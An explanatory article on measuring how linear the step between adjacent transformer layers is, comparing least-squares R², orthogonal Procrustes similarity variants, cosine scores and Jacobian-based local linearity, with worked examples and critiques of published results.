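# Measuring how linear the step between two transformer layers is: least-squares R², Procrustes similarity, CKA and related scores

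## What does it mean to score the linearity of a step between layers?

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every word or word fragment and passes a revised list to the next layer. A linearity score, usually between 0 and 1, measures how well a linear map reproduces that revision. Researchers use several such scores, which can differ widely for the same layer because they do not all measure the same relation between its input and output.

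### How a text becomes two matrices

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of d numbers, called features, and also a point in d-dimensional space. The vector that a transformer holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, one of three models examined in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 features per token.

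Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block gives each token a weighted mixture of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the hidden states. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token's state to another's. The feed-forward block processes each token separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). It multiplies the token's state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix.

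Neither block overwrites the state. Each adds its output to what was already there, and this addition is the residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two sums, which in words are:

state after attention = old state + attention output

new state = state after attention + feed-forward output

The new state is therefore the old state plus an update, where the update is everything the two blocks added. Because this holds at every layer, a hidden state at any depth equals the token's original vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream.

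These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales a state to a standard size before a block reads it. Barez and colleagues drop it because, for one fixed input, it is close to multiplying by a constant and adding a shift. This simplification fails across many tokens because each token has its own scaling factor. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that, as a result, changing the scale of the input to a normalised computation does not change the scale of its output. Normalisation is therefore a source of nonlinearity, as are the attention weights and the function inside the feed-forward block.

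To measure a step, a researcher runs text through the model and records each token's hidden state before and after the layer. These states form two matrices, X for layer l and Y for layer l+1, each with n rows (one per token) and d columns (one per feature). Row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same token, so Y − X holds the updates. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) arranged their data this way in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. So did Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) in *SHIFT-LLM*, where they collected states and updates from a few hundred text samples to repair models with missing layers. Unless otherwise noted, X and Y are mean-centered, so each column averages to zero.

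Stacking token states as rows discards context, because attention lets earlier tokens influence a token's new state, but row i of X contains only that token's own old state. Two tokens with identical rows in X can have different rows in Y because different words came before them, and then no function applied row by row, linear or not, can match both. A score below 1 can therefore come from nonlinearity in the layer's computation or from information that arrived from other tokens. Even an attention block with fixed attention weights, which would be linear in all the tokens' states taken together, could score below 1.

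### The algebra, on a flat sheet

Suppose d is 2, so each token is a point on a sheet of graph paper. A linear map multiplies each row x by a matrix A, giving y = xA. It can turn, stretch, shear or flatten the grid, but it keeps straight lines straight, even spacing even, and the origin in place. An affine map, y = xA + b, also shifts every point by the same amount b. With centered data the best b is zero, which is one reason papers often call both kinds of map "linear". Rotations turn the sheet and reflections flip it over. Both are called orthogonal maps, and they leave every distance unchanged.

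The variance of a feature is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The sum of the variances of all features, called the total variance, measures how widely the cloud of tokens spreads. Covariance measures whether two features rise and fall together. If they do, the cloud tilts upward to the right when one feature is plotted against the other. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If X is centered, its squared Frobenius norm is n times the total variance.

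A linear map turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the map's singular values are the ellipse's half-widths along its long and short axes. A rotation has singular values 1 and 1, while a map that triples heights and leaves widths unchanged has 3 and 1. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin, whatever their lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

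### Same, rotated, or merely linear?

Claims that a step is "almost linear" tend to conflate three questions. An example with four tokens at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), is enough to show how the questions differ.

A layer leaves a state nearly the same when its update is short compared with the state. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is then close to 1. But cosine similarity ignores length, so it can also be high when a state changes a lot. A layer that rescaled every state to length 1 would score a perfect cosine of 1, even though it would move long states a great deal. That layer would not even be linear, since it would map a state and its double to the same point.

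Procrustes similarity measures how close the next state is to a rotated copy of the old one. A quarter turn sends each corner of the square to the next corner, so every token's cosine similarity with its old state is 0. The distances between tokens do not change, and one rotation takes X to Y without error. Rotations matter because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. However, this requires the same rotation at every layer. The residual connection carries the old state forward on the old axes, so a layer can produce a quarter turn only through a very large update. To get from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), it has to add (−2, 0), which is about 1.4 times as long as the state.

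The least-squares linearity score measures how well a linear function of the old state can predict the next one. It is the share of Y's variance that the best unrestricted linear map explains. Suppose a layer triples the second feature, turning the square with corners (±1, ±1) into a tall rectangle with corners such as (1, 3). No rotation does this, even with an overall rescaling, but the matrix with 1 and 3 on its diagonal does it exactly, so the score is 1. Now suppose a layer sends (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, 0), and the other two corners to (−1, 0). A linear map must send opposite points to opposite points, but this layer sends opposite corners to the same point. The best linear map therefore sends everything to zero, which explains none of the variance.

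Leaving X unchanged is a rotation by zero degrees, and every rotation is a linear map. Measured by squared error, the best linear map therefore fits at least as well as the best rotation, which fits at least as well as leaving X unchanged. But a high least-squares score doesn't imply that either of the other two fits well, so the layer may change its input a lot or barely at all. This ambiguity matters in practice because Razzhigaev and colleagues, who reported linearity of about 0.99 between successive layers, also found that the states of adjacent layers have high cosine similarity.

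### Why anyone wants to know

Linearity matters in practice because if a step is linear, one matrix can replace an entire layer, saving memory and computation. With 4,096 features, that matrix has about 16.8 million entries, less than a tenth of the number of parameters in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. Applying two linear maps in a row is the same as applying a single map whose matrix is the product of the two, so a run of linear layers would reduce to one matrix multiplication.

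*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses fitted linear maps to skip layers, and also tries them separately on the attention, feed-forward and normalisation steps. *ReplaceMe* (2025) removes several consecutive layers, fits one linear transformation to replace them, and folds it into the weights of the feed-forward block just before the removed layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaces only the feed-forward blocks of twelve middle layers, using linear maps fitted on 10,000 tokens. It swaps them in one at a time, with a little retraining after each swap. Because attention stays in place, success is evidence about the linearity of the feed-forward block, but weaker evidence about the full step from X to Y.

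Replacing layers with fitted maps can reduce a model's accuracy. Bahri and colleagues replaced a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with an affine map fitted by least squares. Under one rule for choosing the layers, removing them lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 71.0% to 43.3%, and adding the maps raised it to 59.1%. On Vicuna-7B, with a different rule, adding the maps lowered accuracy further, from 55.3% to 50.9%.

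The other reason is interpretability, the study of how these models work internally. Researchers often find a direction in the space of hidden states that is associated with a concept such as truthfulness. They use the direction to probe a state, by measuring how far the state lies along it, or to steer the model, by adding it to the state to change what the model writes. If the step to the next layer is linear, a direction found at layer l has a definite counterpart at layer l+1.

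A direction's counterpart after the step depends on whether the direction is used for steering or for probing. Suppose the step triples the second of two features and leaves the first unchanged. Adding (1, 1) to the old state adds (1, 3) to the new one, so the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). A probe along (1, 1) adds the two features of the old state. To get the same number from the new state, the probe must divide the second feature by 3, so it becomes (1, 1/3). If the step is a rotation, the steering direction and the probe become the same vector. A researcher who wants to carry directions across a step therefore benefits from knowing whether it is a rotation or only linear.

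Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules between different language models, where the algebra is the same. Probes transferred by a fitted linear map kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The steering direction kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria. A map may fit well enough to transfer a probe but not a steering direction.

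### One map for many tokens, or one derivative per token

The scores discussed so far measure a global fit, in which a single matrix A has to serve all n tokens. In this literature, "linear" can also refer to a local approximation given by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a layer's output responds to a tiny change in one particular input. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians at every layer of their three models for 1,000 text samples, obtaining a separate matrix for each sample.

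*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approximation becomes exact as the change shrinks to zero, and that it holds over a shorter distance where the function curves more. Every smooth function is linear in this local sense, but local linearity does not guarantee that a single line fits well overall. For example, the absolute value |x| has slope 1 at every positive number and −1 at every negative one. For tokens spread evenly on both sides of zero, the best single line is flat and explains none of the variation. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) is about linearity at a given input, so its title can be true even if the global fit is poor.

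A local derivative can be applied to other inputs if it hardly changes from one input to another. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* relies on this when it builds an affine map from a derivative to model a relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead averages derivatives over 1,000 prompts. Its method, the Jacobian lens, produces one matrix per layer that maps a hidden state to the final layer.

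An averaged derivative looks much like a global fit. Yan and colleagues show that it equals the least-squares slope if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. For y = x³ with x drawn from a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If x only takes the values −1 and 1, the derivative is still 3 at both points, but x³ equals x there, so the best line has slope 1.

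Hidden states are far from Gaussian. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, noting that a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They add that an average of derivatives need not resemble any single derivative. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B the discrepancy shrinks as the starting layer approaches the final one, so it may be modest for adjacent layers. But all their measurements end at the final layer, so they do not show whether it is modest for a step in the middle of the stack.

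The two approaches also treat context differently. A derivative with respect to one token's state holds the other tokens fixed, while a global fit compares real tokens, each in its own context. If certain features tend to appear in certain contexts, the fitted map includes part of what attention added from other tokens. The best A can therefore change with the text, even though the layer's weights stay the same.

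## How does the least-squares linearity score work?

The figure of 0.99 for adjacent layers comes from a score that Razzhigaev and colleagues computed in four steps:

1. Center X and Y.
2. Divide each matrix by its own Frobenius norm, which makes its squared entries add up to 1. Call the results X̃ and Ỹ.
3. Find the d × d matrix A that brings X̃A closest to Ỹ, measured by the sum of squared differences over all tokens and features.
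4. Subtract that smallest sum from 1.

In symbols:

score = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖², with the minimum over all matrices A

Setting A to zero gives an error of exactly 1, so the best A has an error of at most 1, and the score lies between 0 and 1. Razzhigaev and colleagues wanted a bounded score because the scale of hidden states varies from layer to layer, and a plain squared error would vary with it.

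### Why the score equals R²

R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the target's variance that a regression explains, and it is the usual measure of how well the regression fits. The four steps give the same R² even though they look different.

Dividing X by its norm has no effect at all. If X shrinks by a factor of 10, a matrix A with entries ten times larger gives the same product, and the search already includes that matrix. Dividing Y does matter, because it sets the unit in which step 3 measures the error. Let B be the map between the original, undivided matrices, which is A multiplied by ‖Y‖/‖X‖. Then X̃A equals XB/‖Y‖, and the score becomes

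score = 1 − min ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖², with the minimum over all matrices B

The denominator is n times the total variance of Y, and the numerator is n times the variance that the map leaves unexplained, so the score is the R² of a regression with d targets. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, had already listed this R² among the ways to compare two layers, and said they knew of nobody who had used it that way. Their formula predicts X from Y, so X and Y must be swapped to score a step from X to Y.

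The best map has a closed form:

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

XᵀX is n times the covariance matrix of the old features, and XᵀY is n times the covariance matrix between the old and new features. If some old features are exact linear combinations of others, XᵀX has no inverse, but using the pseudoinverse instead still gives a best map. Papers that store tokens as columns, such as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), write the same solution with the map on the left.

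### A worked example

Suppose the four tokens are again at the corners of a square, and a layer triples the first feature and adds the product of both features to the second, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (3x₁, x₂ + x₁x₂). The product x₁x₂ is the nonlinear part.

| Old state | New state | Best linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, −1) |
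| (−1, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (3, −2) | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The columns of both matrices already average to zero. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 4, and XᵀY is diagonal with entries 12 and 4, so B is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. The map recovers the tripling but none of the product. The squared entries of Y add up to 44 and the squared errors to 4, so the score is 1 − 4/44, or about 0.91.

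The map explains all of the variance in the first feature and half of the variance in the second, where the squared error is 4 out of 8. A plain average of the two would be 0.75. The score is higher, at 0.91, because it weights each feature by its share of the total variance, here 36/44 and 8/44. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives this identity for any regression with several outputs, and *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) defends the weighting because R² otherwise stops being a proportion of variance. However, *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, takes the plain average by default. Two researchers with the same data and the same fitted map can therefore report different scores, 0.91 and 0.75.

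If the layer multiplies the first feature by 10 instead of 3, the total rises to 408 and the score to 0.99, even though the second feature behaves exactly as before. So a map can score 0.99 and still miss half the variance of one of the two features.

Real models have features with variance this uneven. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found that one output feature in an early feed-forward block of GPT-2 had about 100 times the median variance, so it reports the median R² over features alongside the weighted score. A feature or direction with little variance can still be important. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a model that kept only the 8 of 768 directions holding 95% of the variance had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 3,441, compared with 47 when it kept all of them.

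The weighting also makes the score depend on direction. In the example, predicting the old states from the new ones still recovers all of the first feature and half of the second. But the two old features have equal variance, so the reverse score is 0.75, whether the layer multiplied by 3 or by 10. Lost information can also make the two scores differ. A layer that sets the second feature to zero scores 1 forwards, because it is linear, and 0.5 backwards, because the new state contains no information about the second feature.

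Kornblith and colleagues describe this asymmetry in terms of which transformations leave the score unchanged. Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor's features does, because the regression can undo it. For the target's features, only rotations, reflections and rescaling by one common factor do. Stretching the target features that a linear map already predicts well can therefore raise the score.

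### A "Procrustes" score without rotations

Razzhigaev and colleagues report a "Procrustes similarity score of 0.99" in their abstract, including in the version published in August 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the body of the paper, they explain that the formula is almost that of Procrustes similarity, except that it minimizes over all linear maps instead of only the orthogonal ones. This is a larger change than the wording suggests, since a layer that only stretches one feature gets a perfect score.

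Later papers have repeated the Procrustes label. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) refers to "generalized Procrustes analysis for arbitrary linear transformations". This is an unfortunate name, since generalized Procrustes analysis already referred to the statistician John Gower's 1975 method for aligning several sets of points at once, with rotations. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) cites the 2024 finding as a Procrustes similarity of 0.99 and abbreviates its own score to PS, although that score minimises over all linear maps. It also defines a "centered" version, in which the target is the update instead of the next state. Both versions use mean-centered data. The formula is a safer guide than the name because it shows which matrices the minimum runs over.

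### What the 2024 study found

Razzhigaev and colleagues applied the score to openly available decoders (transformers that predict text from left to right) from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other families. They plotted each step's score against the layer's relative depth. The scores were close to 1 in every model, but much lower when they used the update as the target. Their experiments do not support their claim that the near-linearity is "exclusive to transformer decoders", because they concentrated on decoders and list as a limitation that the results may not generalise to encoders, which read a text in both directions.

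They also measured how linearity changes during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. For this they used open models that come with saved copies from different stages of pretraining. The state score, averaged over layers, gradually fell from one copy to the next in every model they examined.

Fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training on a particular task, seemed to have the opposite effect. The study covered seven models (three sizes of OPT, three of GPT-2, and Llama2-7B) and four tasks (three reading and inference tests, and reward modelling, in which a model learns to rate answers). The score rose in all 28 combinations. The smallest rise was 0.004, for the smallest GPT-2 on CB, a set of inference problems, and the largest was 0.382, for OPT-1.3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Some of the increases are uncertain, such as 0.081 ± 0.070 for Llama2-7B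 on CB.

However, the pretraining curves show the state score, while the fine-tuning figures are changes in the update score. The state score can fall because a layer's updates grow longer relative to the states, even if a linear map predicts the updates as well as before. The study therefore does not establish that fine-tuning reverses what pretraining did, although its conclusion suggests this.

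Later measurements only partly support the finding of scores near 1. Mussabayev and Mussabayev applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take images as well as text. They found almost perfect linearity across 32 layers, with a slight decline in later layers for LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, and took this to agree with the 2024 result. The evidence for text is weak because they had only 1,563 text tokens for 4,096 features, and with fewer tokens than features a linear map can fit perfectly whatever the layer does. The image tokens are a better test because there were 21,964 of them.

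*Variance Is Not Importance* reports an R² of about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, but in Mistral 7B the score varies widely, with 0.17 in the first layer, 0.58 in the sixteenth and 0.93 in the last. The Mistral figures would contradict the idea that decoders in general are close to linear at every depth if the target was the full next state, but they would not be surprising if the target was the update.

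### Errors token by token

Because the score is a single number per layer, it doesn't show whether the linear map predicts a few tokens badly. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the errors had a long tail, with most tokens near the linear prediction and a few far from it. They suggested that rare features on a small number of tokens trigger strongly nonlinear behaviour, and that these tokens matter a great deal for what the model does.

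The toolkit presented in *LLM-Microscope* makes such tokens visible. It fits one map A to all the tokens, then records for each token the distance between the predicted and the actual new state:

error of token i = ‖xᵢA − yᵢ‖

If xᵢ and yᵢ are rows of the centered and normalised matrices, the tokens' squared errors add up to 1 minus the score. In the four-token example, each token contributes 1/44 to this total. The error is an absolute distance, so a token with a very long state vector can have a large error even when the prediction is off by only a small fraction of that length.

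Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues compared this error, averaged over layers, with how much of the preceding text a token's states retain. They measured retention by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from a single token's states. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", while nouns were among the worst. Across 13 models, tokens that retained more context tended to have smaller errors, with correlations from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b. The paper's abstract overstates this correlation by calling it strong. Even at 0.56, the two measures share less than a third of their variance, and a correlation of 0.05 has almost no practical meaning.

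A token's state in X already contains the context it absorbed in earlier layers, so a token-by-token map can use that context. It misses only what other tokens add during the current step. The link can therefore run in this direction even though the map handles each token separately.

### Two earlier scores

Researchers had fitted linear maps to parts of transformers before 2024. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), Zhao, Pascual and colleagues trained a linear layer to imitate the attention and feed-forward computations of BERT, an encoder, without their residual connections. They trained it to maximise the cosine similarity between its outputs and the originals, and used the average cosine as the linearity score. They checked the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The score was 1 when the network had no nonlinear function, and otherwise rose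 as they pushed the weights towards zero, which makes such a network behave more linearly.

BERT's states point in broadly similar directions, so even a poor prediction can have a high cosine similarity to the right answer. R² on centered data avoids this problem. To correct for it in the cosine score, Zhao and colleagues estimated c, the average cosine between randomly paired tokens, and replaced the raw score γ with (γ − c)/(1 − c). If c is 0.5, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.8.

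This correction is somewhat too small. If two random states have an average cosine of c, predicting the mean direction for every token gives an average cosine of about √c with the true states. For c = 0.25 that is 0.5, which the correction reduces to 0.33, even though the prediction ignores its input. R² is 0 for a prediction that always equals the mean.

Zhao and colleagues found that over the first three layers, the feed-forward computation became less linear while the attention computation became more linear. Both then stayed roughly level until about the tenth of the twelve layers, after which both became more linear. Zhao and colleagues chose not to compare the two computations with each other, because the nonlinearity they measured in attention comes mainly from gathering information from other tokens.

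*Jump to Conclusions* uses a score closer to the later one. It fits least-squares maps between whole layers, including the residual connection, for every pair of an earlier and a later layer in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. The maps are fitted on one randomly chosen token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and scored on 3,000 other sentences. Its numbers are hard to compare with the 2024 ones because its R² is a plain average over features and is computed on held-out data, and because its maps have no constant term even though the fitting formula does not center the states.

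The paper also computes the same R² for a useful baseline, the earlier state left unchanged. The linear maps did better than this baseline in both models. In BERT, the unchanged state failed completely for most pairs of layers, so the fitted map made a real difference there. A single score such as 0.99 doesn't show how much the map improves on the unchanged state.

### What a low score leaves open

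Information from other tokens can lower the score even when a layer is linear in the whole sequence, and how far the score falls depends on the text. Suppose each state has a single feature, and a layer adds to each token's state the old state of the token before it:

yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁

A token-by-token map can only predict the second term, xᵢ₋₁, from xᵢ. If all states have the same variance and neighbouring tokens have correlation ρ, the best map multiplies xᵢ by 1 + ρ, and the score is (1 + ρ)/2. The same layer therefore scores 0.5 on a text where neighbouring tokens are uncorrelated and 0.9 on one where their correlation is 0.8. A regression that also received xᵢ₋₁ as a predictor would score 1 on both texts.

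A low R² isn't always evidence of nonlinear computation. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted linear maps from a token's state in one layer to the same token's state several layers later. They then computed R² separately for individual features, which are directions in the later state that a separate tool had identified as meaningful. They interpret a high R² as a sign that the model carried the feature forward linearly, and a low R² as a sign that later layers created it through nonlinear computation. Many features had an R² above 0.95 when the two layers were close together, and fewer did when the layers were further apart. But attention could have copied a feature linearly from an earlier token, and the method would class that feature as newly created. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that same-token maps may miss what attention brings in from other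 tokens. They also say that their maps test particular features and that they aren't claiming the network is linear.

One way to avoid this problem is to score a part of the layer that handles each token separately, since missing context cannot lower its score. Whipp did this for the feed-forward blocks of three small models, using 15,000 to 30,000 tokens per block and holding out a fifth of them for scoring. The scores vary widely even within GPT-2, where the third block scores 0.996 and the ninth scores 0.22. Pythia-160m has the same width, number of layers and activation function as GPT-2, but its second block scores 0.45, compared with 0.95 for GPT-2's. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a block is.

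These scores leave out the residual connection, so they are consistent with a state score near 1 for the same model. They show that a stack whose steps look almost linear can contain strongly nonlinear blocks. Whipp also checked whether simple products, like x₁x₂ in the four-token example, explain what the linear map misses, by adding a small set of them to the fit. This raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by at most 0.13 in any of the 36 blocks.

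## What does orthogonal Procrustes similarity add?

The least-squares score is 1 for every linear step, even one that triples one feature and erases another. Orthogonal Procrustes similarity allows only rotations and reflections, so it is high only when the cloud of token vectors keeps its shape. If the least-squares score is high and the Procrustes score is low, the step is close to linear but stretches some directions more than others.

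### Finding the best rotation

The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings XQ closest to Y. Because Q preserves lengths, ‖XQ‖ equals ‖X‖, and the squared error expands to

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨XQ, Y⟩

where ⟨XQ, Y⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. Only this last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes it largest.

The singular value decomposition gives the answer. It writes any square matrix as an orthogonal matrix, times a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values, times another orthogonal matrix. Applied to XᵀY, it gives

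XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

Substituting this into ⟨XQ, Y⟩ gives σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … + σ_d z_dd, where the σ's are the singular values and the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself. Its rows have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

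Q = UVᵀ

The largest possible value of ⟨XQ, Y⟩ is then the sum of the singular values. Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove it for the opposite task of rotating Y onto X, where the answer is VUᵀ. (Their lemma prints the two factors in the wrong order, but the proof has them right.)

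Dividing the sum by the sizes of the two matrices gives a number between 0 and 1:

ν = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_d) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

ν is the cosine similarity between XQ and Y when each matrix is read as one long list of numbers. For the quarter turn of the square, XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), so both singular values are 4 and their sum is 8. X and Y each have norm √8, so ν = 8/(√8 · √8) = 1.

### Three numbers with one name

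Papers and software turn ν into a score in at least three ways, all of which go by the name Procrustes.

The first is ν itself. *Geometric Stability* (2026) scales both matrices to norm 1, finds the best rotation, and computes 1 minus the squared error divided by the sum of the squared norms. The squared error is 2 − 2ν and the squared norms add up to 2, so the score is 1 − (2 − 2ν)/2 = ν.

The second score, ν², results when the fit also allows rescaling by a single factor s. The squared error between the normalised matrices is then s² + 1 − 2sν, which is smallest at s = ν, where it equals 1 − ν². Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, traces the scaling factor to a 1970 paper by Schönemann and Carroll. Scaling was part of the classical method by 1975, when Gower's *Generalized procrustes analysis* covered it along with translation, rotation and reflection. The *procrustes*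 function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, also rescales, so the "disparity" it returns is 1 − ν².

The third score, 2ν − 1, comes from normalising both matrices, allowing no further rescaling, and subtracting the resulting error, 2 − 2ν, from 1. The formula of Razzhigaev and colleagues would give this score if its minimum were taken over orthogonal matrices only. The score is negative whenever ν is below 0.5.

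*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) uses another variant, 1 − θ/90°, where θ is the angle in degrees whose cosine is ν. The table shows all four scores for the layer that triples the square's second feature, where ν = 16/√320, and for a step with ν = 0.99.

| Score | Square with one feature tripled | Step with ν = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.89 | 0.99 |
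| ν² | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2ν − 1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1 − angle/90° | 0.70 | 0.91 |

All four rise with ν, so they rank a model's layers in the same order, but their averages can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has two steps with ν = 0.8 and another has steps with ν = 0.6 and 0.98. The first has the higher average ν (0.80 against 0.79), but the second has the higher average ν² (0.66 against 0.64).

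Skipping the normalisation can even change how layers rank. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes that its Procrustes R² has no lower bound. Without normalisation or rescaling, the R² of the best rotation is 2rν − r², where r is ‖X‖/‖Y‖. A layer that doubles every state scores 0.75 and one that shrinks every state to a third scores −3, although both preserve the shape exactly and have ν = 1. Transformer steps often change the overall size of the states, so a paper that reports a Procrustes score needs to state how it handled scale.

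### A ladder of maps

Of these variants, ν² is the one to compare with least-squares R², because both are shares of Y's variance that a fitted map explains. One more score completes the set. Let c be the cosine similarity between X and Y, each read as one long list:

c = ⟨X, Y⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

If the only permitted map multiplies all of X by a single number, the best fit explains a share c² of Y's variance, by the same calculation that gave ν². The three scores then satisfy

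c² ≤ ν² ≤ R²

The maps remain nested when one rescaling is allowed. Each search includes every map in the previous search, so the explained share cannot fall from one search to the next.

The three scores differ on an extended version of the earlier worked example. The layer there tripled the first feature and added the product x₁x₂ to the second. Suppose it then rotates the whole sheet by 30 degrees.

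| Permitted map | Share of variance explained | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One rescaling | c² = 6/11, about 0.55 | |
| Rotation and one rescaling | ν² = 8/11, about 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Any linear map | R² = 10/11, about 0.91 | 0.18 |

The first gain comes from allowing rotation. In this example, the best Q is exactly the 30-degree rotation, and the best scale factor is 2, a compromise between tripling one feature and leaving the other unchanged. The second gain comes from allowing features to be stretched by different amounts, including shrinking a feature to zero. The remaining 1/11 comes from the product term, which no linear map from a token's own state can explain.

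The gap between ν² and R² shrinks when the layer adds more content that a linear map cannot predict, even if the predictable part stays the same. The ratio ν²/R² does not change in that case, because it equals the ν² between X and the linear prediction of Y. In the example the ratio is 0.8, which is also the ν² for the square when one feature is tripled and nothing else changes.

Only the squared Procrustes similarity, ν², is guaranteed not to exceed R². If a layer copies every state and adds unpredictable content that makes up 19% of the output variance, then R² is 0.81 and ν is 0.9. Someone who compared these two numbers directly might conclude that a rotation fits better than the best linear map, which is impossible because a rotation is itself a linear map.

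R² is only an upper bound on ν², so the R² of 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported is compatible with any value of ν² up to 0.99. If a layer keeps a single low-variance feature and erases the rest, R² is 1 and ν² is close to 0.

*DuoJEPA* (2026) compares the internal spaces of two separately trained models instead of two layers. It fits a scaled rotation and an unrestricted linear map between the spaces, and scores both on held-out samples. It also fits the rotation to randomly shuffled pairs to measure how good a match can arise by chance. The paper concludes that the two spaces are related by an approximate rotation. The shuffled-pair control would also suit comparisons between layers, since a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of free parameters.

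### What the score ignores

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists four changes that don't affect the Procrustes shape distance: shifting all points equally, rescaling them by one factor, rotating them and reflecting them. These changes don't affect ν either, whether applied to X, Y or both. So ν is 1 both for a layer that does nothing and for one that rotates every state by 90 degrees, and only c differs between the two.

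Reflections rarely matter in a real model. Williams and colleagues give the solution for rotations alone. It differs only if XᵀY has a negative determinant, in which case the smallest singular value is subtracted from the sum instead of added. On the four-token square, both singular values are 4, so this lowers the score of a mirror image from 1 to 0. With 4,096 singular values, subtracting the smallest one hardly changes the sum.

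Stretching a single feature or losing information changes ν. Unlike R², ν has the same value in both directions, because XᵀY and YᵀX have the same singular values. The ladder also applies in both directions, so ν² cannot exceed the lower of the two R² values. For example, the layer that sets the second feature of the square to zero has a ν² of 0.5, equal to its backward R². A high ν² therefore shows that linear maps can predict the new states from the old ones and the old from the new.

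Williams and colleagues showed that the angle whose cosine is ν is a metric. The distance is therefore the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C via B is never shorter than going directly. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses such distances to treat a network's layers as points along a path.

The triangle inequality gives an upper limit on how much change can build up over many small steps. A step with ν = 0.99 has an angle of about 8 degrees. Ten such steps can add up to 81 degrees, which would lower ν between the first and last layer to about 0.15, but they could also partly cancel. Scores for adjacent layers don't distinguish between these cases, so measuring the change across a long stretch of layers requires comparing its two ends directly.

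This angle belongs to a family of distances from Williams and colleagues that differ in how much they whiten both matrices before the rotation. The Procrustes angle uses no whitening. Full whitening transforms the features linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This removes the effect of every invertible linear map, so a layer that only stretches its features by unequal amounts would count as having changed nothing. The angle is then based on the average of the canonical correlations, an older measure of how strongly two sets of variables are linearly related.

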